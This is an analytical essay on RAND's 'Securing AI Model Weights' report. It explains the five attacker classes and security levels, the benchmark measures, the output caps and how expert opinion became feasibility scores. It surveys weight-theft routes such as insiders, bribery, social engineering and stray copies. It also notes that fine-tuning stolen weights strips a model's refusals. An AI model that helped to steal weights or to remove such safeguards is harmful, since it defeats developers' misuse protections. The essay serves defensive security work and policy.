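# RAND's security levels for AI model weights as a public benchmark drawn from private practice

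## What the RAND report is and why model weights are guarded

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) set out five levels of protection against the theft of advanced AI models. They range from SL1, which should stop an amateur, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. For each level, RAND listed the measures a developer would probably need, based largely on interviews with experts in AI companies, government and the security industry. AI developers now cite the levels in their safety policies, as do people who draft codes of practice and technical standards.

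Five of the six authors worked at RAND: Sella Nevo (the lead author), Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. RAND's Meselson Center, which deals with biological threats and emerging technology, produced the report with funding from gifts by RAND's supporters. An interim version appeared in 2023. RAND announced the final report in its newsletter of 30 May 2024, then revised it in June to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and make one addition to an appendix.

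### What a thief gains

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations with a number on every connection. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the network predicts text well, and the final numbers are the model weights. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development, fill a file terabytes in size. Ordinary customers never have access to this file, but send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive text back.

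The weights are very expensive to produce. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that training xAI's later model Grok 4 cost $490 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in the cost of the most expensive training run.

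Even these sums leave out most of what a developer spends on computing, because many experiments precede the run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this went to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 23 and 12 per cent. Someone who steals the finished weights benefits from the earlier experiments without paying for them.

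Running a stolen copy costs little by comparison. RAND estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes (three words make about four tokens). RAND converted this to $0.0065 per word, but must have meant per thousand words. Retail prices are only a rough guide to cost, but they suggest that the best models have become more expensive to run. The Decoder reported a 2026 price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5, ten times RAND's figure, and $6 for Grok 4.5. At the Fable price, the cost of the Grok 4 training run would still buy almost ten trillion tokens. The thief also needs some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of the network), though an expert may be able to infer much of the architecture from the weights.

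Theft also defeats the developer's safeguards against misuse. A developer can monitor what customers ask of a model through the API and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But it can't see the queries of someone who has the weights file, and that person can remove the refusals with a little further training (fine-tuning). Lahav concluded that "you can't be safe if you're not secure" in his joint talk with Nevo, *The AI Security Landscape* (2025).

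In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that how quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants. A better model usually follows within months, so a stolen one becomes less valuable to a country trying to keep up economically, although it might still save years of work. The newer model hardly matters to someone who wants to build a weapon, because if the stolen one was good enough for that purpose when it was taken, it remains good enough.

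Actual thefts have so far given little evidence either way. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The weights of Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, when Meta was giving them to almost anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral posted its Miqu model online, and Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that neither leak was the kind of event the report addresses, since neither company treated the file as critical to protect. The Llama leak did show how easily people can get around a model's refusals once they have its weights. Otherwise, the case for guarding weights depends on what future models may be able to do and on state hackers' record against other well-defended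 targets.

### Why the weights, and what RAND left out

A developer has other secrets worth stealing, such as its source code, training data and model architectures. RAND gave two reasons for starting with the weights. The first is that the weights combine everything that went into the model, while a thief who has only the data or only the architecture still needs the computing power and know-how to train it. The second is that weights are easier to protect. An engineer can memorize the essentials of an architecture, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Much training data comes from public web pages or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of it. Weights that fill several terabytes are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who use them at work do not need to read them directly, because they can run the model through a software interface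 that does not require copying it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat around the time of the interim report that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about protecting "that one file", the model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques behind the models, which sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak in a short conversation. It notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The 2024 report therefore covers the asset that is easiest to contain, and a developer could reach a high security level for its weights while its methods leaked.

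RAND also limited the subject to confidentiality, which means keeping the weights from being copied. It set aside integrity (whether someone has tampered with the model), availability (whether the service stays up), plans for limiting the harm after a theft, and anything that governments might do to help. It also excluded misuse of a model through its normal interface, except for "mimicry" of the weights. Its list of attacks therefore covers distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers that the original gives through the API. Distillation is a current concern, and Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude.

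The report does not cover models that their developers release openly, because there is no point in securing one copy of a file that anyone can download. Some critics thought the existence of such models undercut the whole effort to secure weights. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks when so many weights were already free and so many people knew how to train models. A group from Stanford and Princeton argued in a policy brief that there was little evidence that open models added much risk beyond what already existed. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. The objection is strong for any model that a free one can match, but much weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no free model has. RAND addressed only weights judged critical to secure, and acknowledged that the methods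 for judging this were at an early stage.

### How an attacker might get in

Many break-ins begin with a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed, so the victim has no update to install. An insider is someone with legitimate access to the organisation who steals the weights or helps someone else to do so, whether for money, under threat or out of conviction. Insiders may not need a software flaw. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one is honest. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, a little over a third.

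An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world, but it can still be breached. For $180, anyone can buy a USB cable that looks ordinary but contains a wireless device that takes control of the computer it is plugged into. Security teams therefore rely on several layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights. If each of three layers stops nine attacks in ten, and they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. The protection is much weaker against an intelligence service that holds fifty or a hundred zero-days, because it may have one for every layer.

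### What outsiders could not judge

A company that takes these dangers seriously draws up a threat model, an account of who might attack it, how, and what they would be after. Companies keep their threat models and defences private. RAND thought this was right, because companies cannot usefully explain some of the details to outsiders and could not responsibly publish the rest. But the secrecy leaves outsiders with very little information for judging a company's security. In October 2023, as VentureBeat reported, OpenAI announced that it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights. Nobody outside the company could tell from that whether its defences would stop an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service.

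General security guides, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepted this as reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where a firm is mainly responsible for its own economic health, although firms left to themselves can arrive at very different ideas of good security. But when a theft could harm people who have no dealings with the firm, those people depend on the private judgement of one security team.

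By the end of 2023, such promises had begun to matter in public policy. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a safety framework, a policy that ties a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. These safeguards included security, and such frameworks often named the kind of attacker a model should withstand, but RAND found that they did not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. A White House executive order, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government how they protected their weights, but officials had no agreed scale for judging the answers.

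RAND wanted to supply a "shared understanding" of how a company's security measures translate into actual security. Nevo later gave the example of a policymaker with no technical training, who could then tell a company that it is at level 3, which is roughly enough against criminals but not against states, and ask it to reach level 5, the level it would need against China.

RAND defined five classes of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money, infrastructure and access available to the attackers. It identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and collected hundreds of real examples of their use. It then estimated how likely each class of operation would be to succeed with each vector. Finally, it proposed the five security levels. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the measures that RAND's experts considered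 the minimum needed to stop the corresponding class of attack.

RAND states in its summary of the four contributions that the security levels "are not meant to be used as a standard." The levels give outsiders a scale on which to place a company's promises, which is much of what people want from a standard, but a standard also needs someone to maintain it and requirements exact enough for an assessor to check. RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction and invited discussion of what they should include. It offered them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", intended only to inform security teams' decisions, not to override them. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise called their own framework descriptive rather than prescriptive.

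## Five kinds of attacker, five security goals and five lists of measures

A security level such as SL3 combines a class of attacking operation, the goal of stopping that class, and a benchmark of measures for reaching the goal. The table gives RAND's definitions of the five classes and the goal for each.

| Class | People, time and money (rough upper end) | What the attackers already have | Examples | Goal of the matching level |
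|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill in security, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
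| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill | Outsiders: major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders: significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading cyber-capable institutions |
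| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so the same group can appear in more than one. A capable criminal gang belongs to OC3 when it works for months on a chosen target, but to OC2 when it sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. For scale, RAND cited a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. One of the most expensive OC5 operations would cost more than the $400 million to $800 million that North Korea allegedly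 spends on its whole cyber programme. A developer at SL4 might therefore stop most of an intelligence service's usual operations and still lose its weights if that service made them a top priority.

The gap between OC3 and OC4 is larger than their budgets suggest. Both budgets come to $100,000 per person, although the OC4 team works for longer. The OC4 attacker's main advantage is what the state has already paid for. The $10 million covers only the one operation, and RAND points out that an agency with a stock of hacking tools can mount another attack for far less than the tools cost to develop. Each class also includes all the abilities of the classes below it, so an OC4 operation may have a senior researcher on its payroll.

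RAND defines each class of operation by its people, time and money, so what each class can do will change as hacking tools improve. RAND estimated what each class could do in 2024 and warned that some estimates might change substantially.

The wording of the goals is more cautious at the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this of the system. RAND attached no probability to "likely" in these definitions, and did not specify whether it applies to one operation or to all those a developer might face. The difference can be large. A system with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of ten independent operations has only about a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

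Such hedges are easy to lose in quotation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations", omitting "be claimed to" and "most". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the original definitions unchanged in July 2026, but renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from their new levels for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. A company could reasonably aim for both WSL4 and ISL2, so "SL4" alone no longer shows which asset it covers.

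### The goal and the benchmark

"SL3" can mean either the security goal or the benchmark. The goal is that crime syndicates and insiders who try to steal the weights will probably fail. The benchmark is the list of measures meant to achieve that goal. A developer that claims to be "at SL3" may mean that it has the listed measures in place, or that it expects to withstand the attackers. An assessor can in principle check each measure, but nobody can directly check whether the developer would withstand attacks that mostly have not happened yet.

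RAND defined the levels by their outcomes but also used their labels for the lists of measures. The SL4 benchmark begins by requiring "all the controls from SL1–SL3", where the labels can only mean the lists.

Experts would expect a developer that consistently falls short of the list to fall short of the goal as well. But the list is only an estimated minimum, so completing it does not guarantee that a developer meets the goal, and RAND accepted that the best arrangement for a particular organisation might differ from the benchmark. RAND also accepted equivalents to outside standards. The SL3 list includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of American rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified information, "or equivalent". At SL4 a developer needs controls comparable to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's programme for cloud services, but does not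 necessarily need the certificate. SL5 involves protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material, without government accreditation.

### What each benchmark adds

The benchmarks are cumulative, and RAND generally put a measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack that it blocks.

| Level | Access to the weights | Suggested limit on output | Independent layers | Security team |
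|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of who used the weights and when | None | None | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team, with physical security keys | None | None | Qualified people on call at all hours |
| SL3 | At most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with access in an isolated room, 20 able to make copies | Under 1 per cent of the weights' size a year, on one type of interface | Two | Two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger |
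| SL4 | Only through simple, specialised hardware | About 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, over all connections | Four | About 100 people, at least ten of them with experience of state-level attacks |
| SL5 | Never alone | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | Eight | As SL4, plus a dedicated team that hunts for zero-days |

An ordinary company gets much of SL1 by using modern devices and a large cloud provider. It encrypts the weights as best it can, makes employees log in with a second factor such as a code from a phone, and reviews its own security once a year. RAND thought these measures were not enough for reliable security "against all but the most trivial attackers".

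At SL2, the company applies standard security practices everywhere. It keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops and has outside specialists try to break in. The security team sends staff fake phishing emails and trains those who fall for them. It also either blocks improper copies of the weights or regularly searches the network for them. However, the attackers SL2 is meant to stop do not include insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

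SL3 brings the first large change for researchers, who can no longer simply open the weights file. RAND suggested three ways for them to work:

- They can use a reviewed interface, which might accept text and return only the model's answer. The review has to be thorough. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone can run it again and again until they have the whole model.
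- They can run any code they like on a secure machine that lets out very little data.
- They can work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring storage devices in or out.

Many popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) fit none of these options because they give full access to the weights. A developer aiming for SL3 would have to rebuild these tools or move the work into the isolated room.

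The remaining SL3 measures address insiders, who first count as a threat at this level. The company checks the background of every employee, and screens those with access to the weights every six months. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The outside team that tests the defences receives an employee's login to find out what a dishonest colleague could do. The deadline for installing security updates on employees' devices also shortens, from two weeks at SL1 to seven days at SL2, and to two days for critical updates at SL3.

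SL3 is also the first level with "independent security layers". The security team must believe that each layer would hold even if every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test, even if another layer would have stopped the thief. The number of layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers have more zero-days. RAND gave no calculation for these numbers and left each security team to work out what its layers would be.

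At SL4 the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights sit on a separate machine or in a separate data centre, and all data going in or out passes through limited-bandwidth cables and simple devices that cannot run arbitrary code. The developer also uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor. This technology was not ready for production on AI chips in 2024, but RAND included it because experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet the SL4 requirements for storing weights.

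At SL4, the security team can also veto a product or a change to the working environment, even a commercially important one. The company vets its investors, keeps the details of its security system secret, and waits at least 24 hours before approving changes to the code that handles the weights. The delay gives other employees time to notice a malicious change proposed overnight.

SL5 offers two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expected developers to use for training and some research. The other is a new kind of hardware for running the model as a product, which would return answers without releasing the weights. It is modelled on the hardware security module, a device that uses a cryptographic key without ever releasing it. SL5 also calls for armed guards at the site and a trusted colleague beside everyone who works with the system. If the service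 breaks down, staff leave it down rather than connect an outside device to repair it. No product could meet one of the hardware requirements as written, because it specifies "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, an American cryptographic equipment standard with only four levels.

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." It said that existing products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it knew of no working version of the special hardware. RAND had avoided measures that depended on new research, so the remaining work was mainly development and construction. It suggested that this might take five years and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

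Almost two years later, SL5 was still a plan. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, and their March 2026 draft concentrates on the work that takes longest, such as building secure facilities and influencing chip design. They found that commercial AI chips still fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack.

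### When the list and the outcome come apart

A developer that had put every SL3 measure in place would still miss the SL3 goal if a copy of the weights survived on a forgotten backup drive. RAND says a thief can take the weights through such a copy, however secure the rest of the system is. For an average technology company with SL1 protection, its experts put the chance that an amateur operation could exploit a less secure copy at 20 to 40 per cent. For a standard state operation, they put it above 80 per cent.

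The developer may also have missed the benchmark, depending on which item the assessor reads. Some items describe an activity, such as regularly searching for stray copies, and the developer may have searched diligently while the drive was unplugged. Others describe a condition, such as keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, and the drive violates it. An assessor who checks only activities would pass this developer.

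Conversely, a developer may lack a listed measure but get the same result in another way. The SL3 list includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake weights file that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. RAND noted that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. If a developer has no honeypots but detects intruders just as quickly by other means, it has failed an item on the list but may still reach the goal. RAND allowed for this when it distinguished falling short from "achieving similar goals in a slightly different way".

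RAND limited that allowance by warning that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a weakness in another. A substitute therefore has to block the same route of attack as the measure it replaces. Stronger encryption cannot replace background checks, for example, because a dishonest employee with legitimate access does not need to break the encryption.

A third difficulty is that SL3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders. Ten professional hackers working from outside with $1 million have little in common with one angry researcher who has no budget but already has access. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes every measure a developer needs against both.

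Grouping cybercrime syndicates with insiders makes some sense, since an outsider who steals an employee's login looks much like an insider, and many of the same defences stop both. But SL3 requires resistance to both, despite the "or" in "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". A developer with excellent defences against criminal hackers but no insider programme therefore can't claim SL3, and calling it SL2 would hide most of what it had achieved.

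Two developers in different countries could also follow the same list and end up with different levels of security. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to take the weights in secret. It warned that a company will have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

### The output cap in numbers

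An output cap is meant to work when other defences have failed. An attacker who controls the server holding the weights still has to send them out, which takes years if the connection is slow enough. For SL4, RAND suggested limiting total output across all connections to perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. For a 2-terabyte model, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second, so a thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to remove the full file.

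But the thief may not need the full file. A model can still perform decently with only four bits per weight, and parts of some models may be dangerous on their own. When setting such limits, RAND therefore advised, developers should assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, the thief needs 200 gigabytes and can steal that much in two years. A cap based on the smaller size would be 10 gigabytes a year.

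SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, or 600 gigabytes a year. That is six times what SL4 allows for a 2-terabyte model, and SL5's limit is looser than SL4's for any model smaller than 12 terabytes. At the SL5 rate, a thief could remove the whole 2-terabyte model in 40 months, or the useful tenth of it in four months.

The SL4 cap may also apply at SL5, because the SL5 benchmark includes all the SL4 controls. However, the cap covers "continuous output communications" such as network connections, whereas data would normally leave an isolated network on a disc that someone carries out. Read literally, the cap does not cover these discs. Several people must still review and approve each transfer, and no disc may hold more than about a hundredth of the weights. SL5 may therefore still be safer than SL4, because of these restrictions rather than its monthly figure.

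The SL3 numbers are also inconsistent. RAND suggested keeping total yearly output from the machines where researchers run their own code below 1 per cent of the weights' size, which is 20 gigabytes for the 2-terabyte model. It also suggested a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, the total output would be 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of the weights' size. RAND offered these figures as examples, and an assessor who treated them as exact requirements could not apply them all.

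The SL4 cap causes the most trouble for a company that sells its model to the public. A token of English text is about four bytes, so the cap of 3.2 kilobytes a second allows roughly 800 tokens a second. The SL3 benchmark mentions a limit of 100 tokens a second for each customer's login. Eight customers at that speed would use up the cap.

For comparison, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that traffic through Google's API had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second. This total covers more than one model and appears to include the text that customers send in, which the cap does not restrict. But even if only one token in a hundred were output from the model in question, that output would be more than 6,000 times the cap.

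The developer could try to get round this with many separate installations, each holding its own copy of the weights. RAND allowed for several installations but did not make clear whether the cap applies to each one or to all of them together. If it applies to each, the service in this example would need about 6,700 installations. An attacker who controlled them all could collect the full 2 terabytes in little more than a day, which would defeat the purpose of the cap.

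RAND acknowledged that setting the threshold properly would take more research, and its experts argued heatedly over the idea. Some thought developers could limit output without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and very costly. Google's traffic figures support the second group on cost, at least for a mass-market product and a cap near 5 per cent.

The cap makes more sense for a model that a company uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues include a hardware limit in their draft but set no percentage. They state that the limit assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Where that is not true, the developer needs other controls. Their SL5 network has no outside connections, and they have in mind a company whose best models mainly do internal AI research. Such a company could also save bandwidth by removing the model's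 intermediate reasoning before the results leave the protected area. A company with millions of customers would have to meet the SL4 goal another way and explain to an assessor why its approach stops the same attack.

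## How the report gathered and combined confidential knowledge

RAND drew its benchmarks, such as the 5 per cent output cap and the eight independent layers, largely from interviews with 32 experts. It used published sources mainly to support particular statements and put them in context. The levels therefore depend on these experts' judgement and on how RAND combined their opinions.

### Whom RAND asked

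Fourteen of the 32 people consulted worked at frontier AI companies, eight as senior information security staff and six in other senior jobs. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government officials who specialised in information security for national security, six prominent people from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats. The report's conclusion gives the total as 31. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the work took more than a year and that the national security experts came from several countries. Some of those consulted worked in cyber offence and others in defence.

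Nevo said that the team itself "didn't have remotely all of the information" that such a report needed. Eighteen experts, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic, let RAND thank them by name, while others preferred to stay anonymous. RAND did not attribute opinions to individual experts, and it warned that not all of the experts supported every recommendation.

In open-ended interviews, RAND asked experts which attacks AI companies should be dealing with, which of these the companies underrated, and whether the experts knew of any public examples. It also asked what they would most advocate, considering both costs and benefits. Open-ended questions can bring out attacks that the interviewers had never considered, but the answers are harder to compare because the wording varied and the interviewers chose questions to suit each expert.

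The interviewers sometimes asked experts for their views on controversial suggestions from earlier interviews. This was a good way to test surprising claims, but it made the experts' opinions less independent. The interviewers also asked whom else to interview. Recommendations may be the only way to reach people who do secret work, but they tend to lead to people who already know each other. RAND did not say how it chose its first interviewees or how many people declined to be interviewed.

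After the first interviews, RAND sent experts its drafts of the attacker classes, the list of attacks, the table of scores and several versions of the benchmarks. The experts could propose additions and deletions, or argue that a measure belonged at a different level. RAND also held workshops where experts could discuss the scores in person.

### How an attack got onto the list

RAND collected possible attack vectors from published work and from the experts, then looked for cases in which someone had used them successfully against real digital systems. A vector made the final list if it met any one of three conditions:

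- RAND found evidence of a successful attack in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it was new but likely. Several of the AI-specific attacks qualified this way.
- Several experts testified that real attacks had happened but that the evidence was not public. This applied to a small number of advanced techniques that some states use.

Readers cannot check the testimony. Two officials from the same agency may know of the same incident, or may have heard about it from the same colleague, so their agreement may add little. But the list would probably have been worse without the testimony, at least for attacks by states, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. For example, a search of public sources could not have found Operation Rubicon while it was still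 secret. In that operation, American and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades.

The majority rule was easy to meet because it counted only the experts who commented on an attack. If three commented, two could put the attack on the list. This has limited consequences, because a listed attack that scores poorly has little effect on the lower levels.

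Public evidence shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. RAND's examples of candidate placement, in which an adversary gets its own agent hired, include Kim Philby, the Soviet agent in British intelligence, and Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer accused of sending confidential Motorola material to China. A few famous cases don't show how many planted candidates were never hired, so RAND asked the experts to estimate probabilities.

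### How opinions became scores

A feasibility score is an estimate of how likely a single operation by a given class of attacker is to carry out a given attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. With 38 attack vectors and five classes of attacker, RAND needed 190 scores.

So that everyone estimated the same thing, RAND told the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection. If an attack targeted a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they were to assume that the company had that defence. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed other attacks to get them out. The estimates also covered whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, so a low score can mean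 that the attacker couldn't carry out the attack or that it probably wouldn't.

RAND defines the scores in two conflicting ways. Its guidance to the experts bases each score on the member of the class most capable of the attack, whereas a note under the published table refers to "a single arbitrary actor". The difference matters most for OC3, which includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The experts worked from the guidance, so its definition is probably the one to use.

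The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND used these to produce tentative scores, which the experts later commented on. Some experts gave numbers, while others gave ranges or only comments, so RAND could not calculate a true average. RAND described the published scores as a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion, so they don't show how far apart the opinions were.

Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. This saved the experts time, but it left unclear whether everyone accepted an unchallenged score or nobody knew enough to dispute it. RAND did not publish the number of opinions behind each score.

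RAND also discarded opinions that existing evidence directly contradicted. Its example is an expert who calls an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that has already carried it out several times. This was sensible, but it probably removed more low estimates of attackers' abilities than high ones, because a few known attacks can refute a claim that something is infeasible, while proving that a secret agency lacks an ability is much harder. There was also a bias toward low estimates. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain state hacking tools or assumed they were infeasible, and it did not describe giving more weight to experts with direct experience. It warned that the scores might still understate the threat.

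### What a score of 1 allows

An attack that scores 1 can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated, because the score covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent and the attackers make five independent attempts, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 67 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is only about 5 per cent.

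Real attempts are rarely independent. If all five rely on the same weakness and the company doesn't have it, they will all fail. Still, RAND pointed out that when a class of attacker makes many attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises.

The 67 per cent figure applies to a company with only SL1 protection, and any real step towards the weights counts as a success. A company with the SL3 or SL4 measures should do better, but RAND published no scores for such a company. RAND used the scores to help decide which attacks each level should address. They do not show how well the listed measures stop those attacks, so the claim that the SL3 benchmark will probably stop a crime syndicate depends on the experts' overall judgement of the list.

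Against a company with SL1 protection, an amateur operation scores 3 for social engineering, which means tricking people into helping, for example with a fake email. A score of 3 means a 40 to 60 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights, although SL1 is supposed to stop most amateurs. Both can be true if most of the amateurs who succeed at social engineering get no further than a stolen password, but RAND did not estimate how many would stop there.

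Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to judge attacks and defences together in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights. They asked 20 experts to rate both, starting with worksheets sent two weeks before a workshop in May 2025, which let experts form a view before they heard anyone else's. Ten experts came in person and ten took part in their own time. The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the protective measures, to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

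The experts answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. A weakness of this method is that the score reflects how many experts thought an attack was feasible, but not how likely they thought it was to succeed. If every expert gives an attack a 60 per cent chance and votes yes, it gets the same score as an attack that is certain to work.

### From scores to levels

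RAND placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it blocks, counting any score above 1 as feasible. The table applies this rule to six attack vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
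| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker and 4 for OC3, so the defences against it, such as background checks, start at SL3. RAND's category includes persuasion as well as payment, and RAND noted that the attacker can pretend to be anyone. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help an attacker who claims to be trying to slow it down.

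Candidate placement takes more preparation because the adversary trains people before they apply for the job. States have an advantage, since they can use agents trained long before the state took an interest in the company. The score is still 1 at OC3 but rises to 3 at OC4, so RAND placed the defences at SL4. At that level, it added a stricter programme for people with direct access to the weights, comparable to the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. Organisational leverage has the same scores. It covers attackers who gain power over the company itself, for instance by investing in it, and investor vetting also begins at SL4.

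The rule does not explain where every measure was placed. Extortion has the same scores as bribery, yet security guards and other personal protection for senior staff appear only at SL5. The insider programme at SL3 may catch an employee who gives in to a threat, but it does not prevent the threat. Amateurs can get at less secure copies of the weights, but the measure for regulating and monitoring copies across the network does not appear until SL2. RAND said it also considered how measures work together and the need for several layers of defence. It resolved conflicting advice through discussion rather than a formula, so nobody can reconstruct the benchmarks from the scores alone.

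Where the rule does apply, small differences of opinion can move defences from one level to another. Suppose three experts rate a crime syndicate's chance of placing a candidate as 1, 1 and 2. The average rounds to 1, and the defences belong at SL4. If the third expert says 3 instead, the average rounds to 2 and the defences move to SL3. RAND's averages were less mechanical, but the cut-off at 20 per cent works the same way. The cut-off also means that a company can meet the SL3 benchmark without specific defences against an attack that a crime syndicate has an estimated 15 or 20 per cent chance of carrying out.

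RAND used the scores to identify attacks that are probably feasible only for states. Two chapters give the number of these attacks as eight, while the overview of the report's contributions gives it as "about a dozen". This number is a simple measure of how much more a company has to defend against when it moves from SL3 to SL4.

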